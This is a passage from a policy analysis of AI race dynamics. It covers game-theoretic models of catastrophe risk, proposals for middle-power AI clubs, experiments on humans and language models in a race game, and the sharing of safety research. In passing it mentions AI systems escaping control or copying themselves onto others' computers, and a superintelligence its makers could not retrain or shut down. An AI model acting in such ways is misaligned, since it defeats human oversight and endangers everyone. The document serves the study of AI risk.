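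Frontier AI today is more like this last case than the one with the exception, because developers can test one another's released models, although they may hide what they have not released. A club would therefore do the most harm if it entered just behind or just ahead of the leader, and very little if it stayed well behind.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Teams in this first model trade safety for speed directly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has firms divide limited resources between the two. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift spending from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

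The seminar abstract for *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda, 2026) describes a race in which firms finish at random times and the risk of catastrophe depends on the winner's ratio of speed to safety. A catastrophe hurts every firm. If none occurs, the winner takes a prize.

A simple example with invented formulas shows how such a race could work. Suppose n firms have equal resources and each spends a share z on speed. A firm's chance of finishing first is its speed divided by everyone's combined speed, and if it wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability z. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. Firm i's expected payoff is then

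[zᵢ(1 − zᵢ) − (z₁² + … + zₙ²)] / (z₁ + … + zₙ).

If each firm chooses the share that is best for itself, given what the others choose, they all settle on z = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

In this example, the risk rises quickly at first and then levels off, so going from two firms to three raises it more than going from five to ten.

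With more than three firms, each would be better off if AGI never arrived, but they race anyway. If one of five firms dropped out and the others carried on as before, it would still face a 29% risk of catastrophe but have no chance of the prize, so its expected loss would rise from 0.14 to 0.29. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size of this kind in their own model. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

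Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes a catastrophe less likely when the number of firms is below the critical size and more likely when it is above. The same is true in the invented example if firms also care about how soon they win or lose. When firms have very few resources, the risk is about 25% however many firms there are. As each firm's resources grow, the risk falls towards 20% with two firms and rises towards 29% with five.

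This happens because each firm compares winning now with what it expects if the race continues. Below the critical size, a richer firm expects a good chance of winning safely later, so it has more to lose by rushing. Above that size, it mostly expects a rival to cause a catastrophe, and extra resources make that happen sooner, so trying to win first looks better.

This complicates the case for limiting developers' access to chips, because such limits could make an industry of two or three firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The Harris School also reports that a government-backed project that puts safety before speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more careful. An additional developer does not necessarily add risk if it cares less about winning than the others.

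### Gan's condition for racing

A new lab might also bring its own resources, as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), where each lab has its own computing power and a new one takes nothing from the rest. The race begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety and chooses how much of the rest to spend on capability research instead of serving customers. More research means an earlier finish but less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

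Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−H). V is the hazard the industry would add by finishing one month sooner. In the main version of the model, each of N labs accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so a lab that speeds up alone adds V/N.

In return, the lab gets two benefits. It receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate. It also has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Let κ measure how much an early finish helps, and let π be the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. When the labs are level, finishing one month earlier raises a lab's chance of the prize by κ(N − 1)/N². Relative to what the lab can expect in total, this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab therefore speeds up until V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which simplifies to

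V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If the labs chose a common speed to maximise their joint payoff, they would stop where V = r. They would take all of the hazard into account, and they would gain nothing from the prize by going faster, because one of them would win it anyway.

With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month. A racing lab would accept a month's delay only if the delay reduced the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, 33 times the reduction that labs acting together would require.

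A fourth lab raises both terms, because each lab now accounts for a smaller part of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. The new lab's own stake makes the prize a smaller share of the total stakes, but not by enough to reverse the effect. The table is based on a prize worth three times each lab's own stake.

| | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race in months | Probability of catastrophe |
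|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Labs under a common speed rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A fifth lab would change nothing, because four labs already spend everything they can on research after setting aside 5% for safety.

### How much Gan's numbers depend on his inputs

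The 75% figure for three labs is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18-month race, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing on research, and set κ to produce that share. The model produces the 53% and 81% figures, but they depend on the result he fixed for three labs. Gan presents all of this as an illustration, not an estimate of the actual risk.

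A lower starting risk shrinks the differences. If three labs at full speed had a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule would cut it to about 4%, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. At risks below about 12%, no value of κ can make three labs choose the research share he assumed, because concern for the hazard would be too weak to stop them from spending more.

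The direction of the result is easier to defend than its size. The right-hand side of Gan's condition rises with N for any positive r, κ and prize. But this makes labs race harder only if V rises as they do more research, which is not always true. If most of the danger comes from having a powerful model rather than from building the next one, going slowly exposes the world to that danger for longer. With a race of only nine months and the same overall risk, V peaks when labs spend 16% of their computing on research and falls if they spend more.

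Gan's main version also assumes that ten labs working at a given speed are no more dangerous than two, because each accounts for a smaller part of the same total. This might be roughly right if all labs used similar methods and their models had the same flaws, so that they would all fail together or not at all. It is a poor assumption if each lab's model has its own chance of escaping control.

Gan therefore tries a second version, in which each lab has the same hazard however many others there are. The condition becomes

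V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

With the same inputs, the right-hand side is about 8.3% for three labs, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each lab now races slightly less hard as others enter, because its chance of winning the prize shrinks while the danger from its own research stays the same. But there are also more labs that could cause a catastrophe. If each lab kept the same speed when a fourth joined the first three, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 84%. The extra caution offsets only part of this increase, and total risk still rises with each additional lab in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

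So a government could see every developer become more careful after a new one entered and still face a greater total risk.

### What one careful lab can achieve

In the main version of Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the speed set by the common rule, the other two cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The Harris School likewise reports that if a firm convincingly commits to moving carefully, its competitors should slow down.

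This response may weaken as the number of labs grows. For small changes in speed, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's own stake, which is three times with three labs and eight times with four. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up, which could partly offset the benefit of one lab's caution. Immediate publication of all capability findings could also reduce the danger in the model, as could better safety knowledge, though labs respond to better safety knowledge by racing faster.

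### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to set up controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

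Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Each lab can still choose its own speed, so it gains as much as before from going faster. A separate pledge to slow down would not last either, because each lab would do better by breaking it.

The audits could still reduce risk by making labs devote more computing to safety. Gan estimates this effect by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing. The racing labs use the rest for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Combined with a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the probability to 4%.

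Gan's reading is fair to the text of the accord but may be too pessimistic about its practical effect. An auditor's finding could persuade a board to delay a release, which would slow the company down even though the accord sets no speed limit. The model omits this possibility because its audits affect only safety spending. But the board would be under the same pressure as before to overrule the auditor. The accord also does nothing about a Chinese developer or a new club abroad, because all its signatories are American.

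### Letting a rival go first

Competition can also make developers wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms, each deciding whether to release an AI system now or later. A firm that waits can test its system privately and see what happens to its rival's. If the two systems are similar, the rival's release teaches the firm about its own system before it releases it. But if the first firm to release gains a lasting advantage, the other stands to lose a lot by waiting.

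Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that both firms' systems are unsafe and a 40% chance that both are safe. A safe system earns 1 in each of two periods, which the firms split if both are selling. An unsafe system costs 1 in liability, which they also split if both release it, and they then withdraw it. Private tests detect an unsafe system 90% of the time. The table shows one firm's expected payoff, calculated with the formulas from Choi and colleagues.

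| | First mover keeps 60% of the market: release now | Wait | First mover keeps 90% of the market: release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival releases now | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Rival waits | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

When the first mover keeps 60% of the market, each firm prefers to wait whatever its rival does. When the first mover keeps 90%, each firm prefers to release immediately, and both end up with 0.10 instead of the 0.14 they would each get if both waited.

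The firms may also wait longer than their joint profits justify. If tests detect only 70% of unsafe systems and the first mover keeps 60% of the market, both firms wait and expect about 0.05 each. They would expect 0.10 each if they released together and quickly learned whether their systems were safe, but each prefers to let the other release first. Waiting therefore hurts the firms, but it may benefit everyone else if an unsafe system would do far more harm than the firms have to pay for.

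This mechanism fails if a rival's mistake causes a global catastrophe, because nobody could then learn from it. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but less so for a system that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

The model has only two firms, so it cannot show how a third would affect the outcome. A third firm might make waiting more attractive by giving the others another rival to learn from. But it might also lose patience and release early, and a single early release is enough to cause an accident.

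### Whether restraint changes the outcome

In several of these models, developers make one choice and keep to it, whereas actual developers can watch one another and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. A catastrophe becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. The firms can either race or keep to the pace of safety research.

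Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% if they kept pace with safety. Racing then adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms do better by keeping pace if racing carries a risk equivalent to a constant hazard of more than 10% a year. Whether they actually keep pace depends on the risk. They race when it is low, and only keeping pace is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

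A firm that stops cooperating gains only until its rival catches up. If it can hide its progress, it can build a longer lead before the rival reacts, so it has more reason to stop cooperating. Secrecy is therefore dangerous in this model, whereas the 2013 model was safest when nobody knew anyone's capability. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions only once, so they can use information to work out how much safety they can give up, but not to respond to a rival that speeds up.

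Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about high risk. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a player who holds back expects its rival to deploy AGI anyway. Suppose deployment has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which every player loses D, whoever deploys first. Each player then expects to lose 0.2D whether it deploys or waits, so making D ten times larger would not persuade anyone to stop.

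The two conclusions differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reduce the risk by slowing down, while Tan's players cannot. The number of developers probably affects which model is more realistic. If one of two developers stops, the other may feel safe enough to slow down, but one that stops in a group of ten still faces nine rivals and has little reason to think it has made a difference. Both papers have only two players, so neither tests this. Extra developers would also make it harder to notice if one kept racing while the others slowed down.

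### Which assumptions decide the answer

The resources a new developer brings are easier to identify than its effect on other developers' incentives. A club that hired researchers from existing companies and bought chips those companies would otherwise have used would resemble the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which more firms share a fixed pool of resources. A club that paid for new chip factories and trained new researchers would be closer to Gan's model. Risk rises in both cases. In the first, it rises because every firm spends less on safety, and a rule on minimum safety spending would address that cause directly. In the second, such a rule would leave the additional lab and its hazard in place.

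A newcomer's effect depends on how far behind the leaders it is, more than most of the models reflect. Gan's model treats the labs as equals, and the 2013 model draws every team's capability from the same range. A club that remained two years behind the frontier would put little pressure on the leaders and might add little danger of its own. The prediction that an extra developer increases total risk applies most strongly to a developer that can nearly match the leaders and wants to beat them.

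The size of the reward for being first may matter as much as the number of developers. In Gan's calibration, removing one of three labs cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while keeping all three but halving κ, the advantage of an early finish, cuts it to 49%. Similarly, in the simplest formula in the 2013 model, halving enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams. The world might therefore be safer with three developers who could count on a share of the benefits, whoever finished first, than with two who had no such assurance.

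## Whether a club adds a developer to the race or removes one

An AI club can reduce the number of developers in the race if existing developers merge into it and its members stop everyone else from training frontier models. A club of middle powers that builds its own frontier model would instead add a developer. Since most models of the race predict more danger with more developers, these two kinds of club could have opposite effects on safety.

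### Where the proposals fall

Some proposals would remove every developer from the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, because developers are not on track to make it safe in time. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers form a coalition to deter any state, including the superpowers, from building it, and the coalition would have no model of its own.

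The plan that would add the strongest competitor to the race is in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), which sets out what a coalition of democracies would need to reach the frontier and estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. Leicht is sceptical of the idea, and expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others as proof that it could never work.

| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on the number of frontier developers |
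|---|---|---|
| Halt agreement | Stop work on superintelligence everywhere | Takes all of them out of the race |
| Middle-power deterrence | Threaten any state that builds superintelligence | Takes all of them out, if the threats work |
| MAGIC | Give one international body the sole right to build the most advanced systems | Leaves one |
| Intelsat for AGI | Run one US-led project and limit training elsewhere | Leaves one if China joins, or the project and China's developers if it refuses |
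| Belfield's partnership | Invest jointly with American companies | Fewer if the companies merge into it, one more if they keep separate projects |
| Leverage without a model | Bargain for access to other countries' models | No change |
| Brookings' plan | Pool some training and concentrate on industrial uses | Adds one, probably behind the frontier |
| Abecassis and colleagues' plan | Build a competitive frontier model | Adds one |
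| Leicht's plan | Build a frontier model with far more money | Adds one |

Leicht's project would spend about $25 billion buying roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector, including teams from developers such as Mistral and Cohere. This would reduce the total number of AI companies but increase the number near the frontier, so the total can be a misleading measure of whether a club adds a developer to the race.

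### The danger of a merger

A merger reduces racing by putting one organisation in charge of a technology that could give it power over everybody else. Forethought, which proposed Intelsat for AGI, thinks most of the gains from an international project would come from its monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. The monopoly makes those limits more important, because no rival developer could check a government that seized the project. A post in Forethought's newsletter similarly argues that if the United States dominated the world and its political system then failed, the failure would be global.

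How much danger to accept from a merger depends on how much racing it would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a merger cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 10% but raised the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 2% to 8%. The merger would be worth it unless the dictatorship was more than about 1.7 times as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expected the catastrophe to kill everybody would probably accept it. But if the merger cut the chance of a catastrophe by only 2 percentage points, it would be worth it only if the dictatorship was less than a third as bad as the catastrophe.

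The merger is also worth its risks only if it ends the race. If China stayed out, the merger would concentrate power and still leave a race between two hostile sides. In the simplest formula of the 2013 model, a merger that halved the number of developers but doubled the enmity between them would leave the danger unchanged. A US-led merger is therefore much easier to justify if China joins, or at least accepts the same limits on training.

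### Should middle powers build their own frontier model?

A new developer would do less harm if it competed on reliability instead of speed. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on systems for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers may care more about who controls a system, and under which country's laws, than about having the most capable model. Abecassis and colleagues argue that high-value industries need control over their AI tools and confidence in them before using them widely. A developer that sold reliability would have less reason to skip safety tests, because it would lose customers if it did.

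Having a model could also give the club a say in safety rules. Abecassis and colleagues expect members to carry more weight in global AI governance. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for grant proposals, argues that AI development is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democracies shapes it. If the United States and China wanted to limit training, they would need the club to accept the limit too. The club could ask for stricter safety rules in return, or it could refuse to sign.

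This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that a new developer would be too far behind to matter. A model too weak to put pressure on the leaders would also give them little reason to negotiate with the club. The club would gain influence through its model only if it came close enough to the leaders to compete with them.

A club's reasons for building a model would also affect how carefully it did so. Leicht's case for the project assumes that frontier AI will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that nobody can rely on the United States to share it. Governments that believed this would be under pressure to catch up quickly and to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars to their voters, so they would find it hard to delay a model for another six months of tests.

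Forethought's newsletter lists other drawbacks of strengthening middle powers. A world with more strong powers may be more likely to go to war, or to race towards dangerous technologies. It would also be harder to prevent harm from technologies that favour attackers, such as bioweapons. Alerting more governments to the importance of superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner.

At current levels of funding, a middle-power club would be neither very dangerous nor very influential. Brookings reports that five American companies expect to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. In July, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with at most €10 billion of public money. Leicht's plan would cost an average of $125 billion a year. More than half of the total would go on about 3 million advanced chips and the data centres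 to hold them.

A club that did raise the money might still break up. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. The United States could also tempt members away with data centres and exemptions from export controls. Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they could not take back if they left.

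American pressure could begin earlier. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, telling governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The likely target was China's WAICO, but the wording could also cover a middle-power AI project. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter.

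### Leverage instead of a model

Forethought's newsletter advises middle powers not to develop frontier models, because catching up with the United States looks too hard. It suggests that they demand access to American models in return for helping the United States compete with China. They could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and use American AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. If Washington still refused access, they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

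The middle powers could later demand superintelligence that refuses to help any country attack or dominate them. This would work only if the United States could not retrain the system, switch it off or replace it. The newsletter acknowledges that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which might seem insane to Americans. Access to models is a much more realistic goal.

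Caffarra (2026) objects in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that tying European industry to American AI companies would let those companies capture more of it. Europe would offer them permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in return for access it could still lose. Leicht still considers leverage the best option, but warns that economic interdependence does not reliably restrain the current American administration.

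For most middle powers, leverage looks like a better investment than a frontier project for now. It costs less, and a country that hosts a data centre keeps the building and power supply if the deal collapses. Leverage works best for countries that already supply something the United States needs.

Using chip supplies as leverage adds no developer to the race, but it can change how far apart the existing developers are. Supplying the United States with more chips would extend its lead, while carrying out a threat to supply China would help Chinese developers catch up. Which would be safer depends on how a developer behaves when it is behind.

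### When a laggard takes risks

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing to deploy a technology that would give the winner a strategic advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and moves up by chance. In each period, it can wait or deploy. Deploying the most capable version it can build brings a high risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state at the second level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, at lower risk. At the third level, the technology is safe and works every time.

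A simplified example with invented numbers shows when a laggard takes the risk of deploying. Suppose a state at the first level is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 60% chance of achieving nothing and then losing. Suppose also that a disaster does the state 1 unit of harm and losing does it e units. Waiting then does e units of harm and deploying does an average of 0.1 + 0.6e, so the state deploys if e is above 0.25.

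Now suppose the laggard has caught up, so each state has an even chance of winning if both wait. Either can deploy an equally capable version with a 39% chance of winning and only a 1% chance of disaster. The expected loss is e/2 from waiting and 0.01 + 0.3e from deploying, so a state deploys if e is above 0.05.

| Cost of losing, if a disaster costs 1 | If one state is behind, the laggard | If the states are level, each |
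|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Waits | Waits |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Waits | Deploys, with a 1% risk of disaster |
| Above 0.25 | Deploys, with a 10% risk of disaster | Deploys, with a 1% risk of disaster |

The race is safer at moderate enmity if one state stays behind, but at high enmity it is safer if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where the leader may also take more risks to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

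A laggard with almost no chance of winning usually waits. If the gamble in the example had a 2% chance of winning instead of 30%, the laggard would deploy only if e were above 0.83. A middle-power club would therefore be least dangerous while it was hopelessly behind. The danger would be greatest when the club was close enough to gamble but too far behind to win safely, and a project as large as Leicht's could spend years in that position.

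The club members' relations with the leaders in the race would matter just as much. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. A club of American allies would probably behave more like Britain. This could change if more episodes like the June 2026 cut-off convinced its members that American control of AI threatened their independence.

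Stafford and colleagues also extend the model to three states. When enmity and the laggards' chances of winning are both moderate, two evenly matched leaders with one laggard can be safer than three evenly matched competitors or one leader with two laggards. The first arrangement resembles a race in which the United States and China lead and a club trails. But Stafford and colleagues suspect that extra competitors would increase the risk if states could easily steal one another's secrets. Two evenly matched rivals may each wait because they have a good chance of winning with a safe version, and that chance shrinks as more rivals catch up.

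They do not recommend that middle powers simply help one side. Reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to deploy an especially risky technology, might work better.

### When a leader will wait

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a developer that is behind can cause a disaster by deploying a system it does not understand. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that can either race or keep pace with safety research, only the most capable system creates danger, so a follower adds no risk until it overtakes the leader. In the cooperative outcome, the follower develops at full speed while the leader holds back. Once the follower catches up, both firms keep pace with safety research.

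The leader will wait only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races from the start and 0.3396 if it waits for a follower that then keeps racing, so it refuses to wait. The leader also refuses if its capabilities are already too far ahead of safety research, because its existing system would remain dangerous during a long pause.

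Trust matters over a wider range of risks when firms gain mainly at each other's expense. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 40% a year at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast. If its rival's progress at full speed cuts those profits by 20% a year, both racing and restraint are stable when racing carries a hazard of 10% to 20% a year. If the rival's progress cuts them by 36%, the range widens to 2% to 20%. States competing for military advantage may be closer to the second case, where restraint is possible even at low risk, but so is a race that both would prefer to avoid. Fudenberg and Koh study firms, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

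Secrecy makes waiting less attractive. If each firm can hide a new model for six months, one firm can race secretly while its rival develops only as fast as safety research advances. The racing firm then gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before the rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten this delay.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other American developers supported the idea. A middle-power club could make such a slowdown easier by promising not to train anything more capable than the leaders' best model and letting inspectors check. The club would still gain protection from American export orders. If it refused to make that promise, the leaders would have another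 reason to keep racing.

### Experiments with people

Two 2026 papers report experiments that used the same simple game to test how players behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online for 173 two-player races, which 340 participants completed. Each player ran a company. In every round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn more money.

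The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The results about competition come from analyses the researchers chose later, which makes chance findings more likely.

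In those analyses, the clearest influence was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Falling behind had a smaller effect. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This smaller effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113).

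The effect of position also depended on the player's previous choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis of all rounds found a similar weak tendency. This may be because unsafe choices move players into the lead, so many of the leaders were already taking risks. The evidence that people copy a rival's risks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

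### Experiments with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared their choices with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

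Each model also varied less than the human group. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. GPT-5-nano produced three of them, all mostly safe, in 95% of its sequences.

They also ran 180 races among three to five copies of two OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model chose unsafe development.

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
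|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of players grew. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed too, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

Without a personality in its instructions, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led or tied for the lead. The pattern reversed when the instructions gave the company's executive a moderate or high appetite for risk. Pham and colleagues tested some models with a full range of such instructions, and for these, changing the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If AI agents advised governments in a race, the agents' instructions could matter more than their country's position.

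It is also uncertain how well the seven models followed the game, since Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

### From a game to governments

Governments face pressures that neither experiment included. The human players were strangers in a game that lasted fewer than ten rounds on average. They could not negotiate, form alliances or inspect each other's work, and they always knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were. A government would make such choices over years, with incomplete intelligence about its rivals, while ministers, generals and companies argued over what to do. It might also believe that losing would threaten the country's survival.

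The game also leaves out the danger an AI race poses to everyone. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who took risks and lost faced no penalty for them. In a global catastrophe, a state would suffer even if it finished last, and that prospect might make it more cautious.

A better experiment would give some players a head start at random, make every player bear the losses from a disaster, and compare two-player races with three-player races. It could also let players merge or agree to stop. The experiment would then test whether an extra competitor makes people more reckless and whether a merger makes them safer, though governments might still behave differently from the players.

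## Sharing safety research with non-members

If an outside developer lost control of a powerful AI model, the damage could reach an AI club's members as easily as the developer's own country. The club would therefore seem to gain by sharing whatever it learns about preventing accidents with non-members. In the early 1960s, the United States similarly shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

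### When a gift of knowledge helps the giver

Sharing safety research with an outsider benefits members only if the outsider could do serious harm, lacks the knowledge and would use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outside developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost members $500 billion, and that one of the club's methods would halve that chance. Sharing the method would be worth $5 billion a year to members if the developer was certain to use it, and $2 billion if there was a 40% chance that it would. The club should share the method if the advantage members would lose is worth less than that. If the developer was far behind the frontier and had only a 0.01% chance of such an accident, sharing the method would be worth $10 million a year, assuming the same 40% chance of use.

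How likely outsiders are to use a safety method depends largely on how much time and money it takes. They are much more likely to adopt a monitoring program that runs in the background at little expense than a test that delays a release by three months. A club that wanted to protect itself from outsiders' accidents would therefore spend some of its safety budget on making existing methods faster and less expensive to use.

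Outsiders may also have much of the knowledge already. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and that American and Chinese researchers also work together on AI safety. Although most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors, a club that kept all its safety research secret would have to stop some of its own scientists from working with outsiders as they do now.

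### Which research is risky to share

Some safety research also makes models more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues warned. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made chatbots less likely to give harmful answers and also much more useful.

Bucknall and colleagues judge possible areas of cooperation by four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. The table summarizes their assessment of four areas.

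| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, or ways to check claims about AI systems | Unlikely in most cases | Small if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols and best practices | Unlikely | Very small | Avoidable | Little, though states may bend standards in their own favour |
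| Shared infrastructure, such as software and computing power | Possible | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on what members connect to it | Considerable |
| Methods for evaluating models | Mostly indirect | Possible | High for subjects such as cyberattacks, low for bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier places to start. But each area contains both safe and risky work.

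Within verification, methods for labelling AI-generated images and text reveal little about how to build a better model. Methods for checking how much computing power a country has used for training are harder to share. The two sides might need to discuss the design of their chips, and an inspector counting processors in a data centre could learn about its security system. Some proposed devices avoid part of this problem because they work without detailed knowledge of the chips. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, carries some risk of improving capabilities because it could uncover properties of a model that its developer did not know about. So far, it is poorly suited to large language models.

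Protocols are safer to share because they mostly contain what the parties already know. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would let governments compare accidents without disclosing how any model works. Countries could agree on standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own security arrangements secret, as they already do with cryptography. They can also review the published evidence together, as thirty countries, including the United States and China, did for the interim international report on AI safety in 2024.

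Sharing infrastructure and evaluation methods requires more care. Software for running tests is fairly safe to share, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing and research body, already publishes such a program, called Inspect. A shared cluster of chips is riskier, because a partner could use it to train a dangerous model. Evaluators also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built this idea into their products. A rival that received a new technique of this kind might gain more capability than safety from it.

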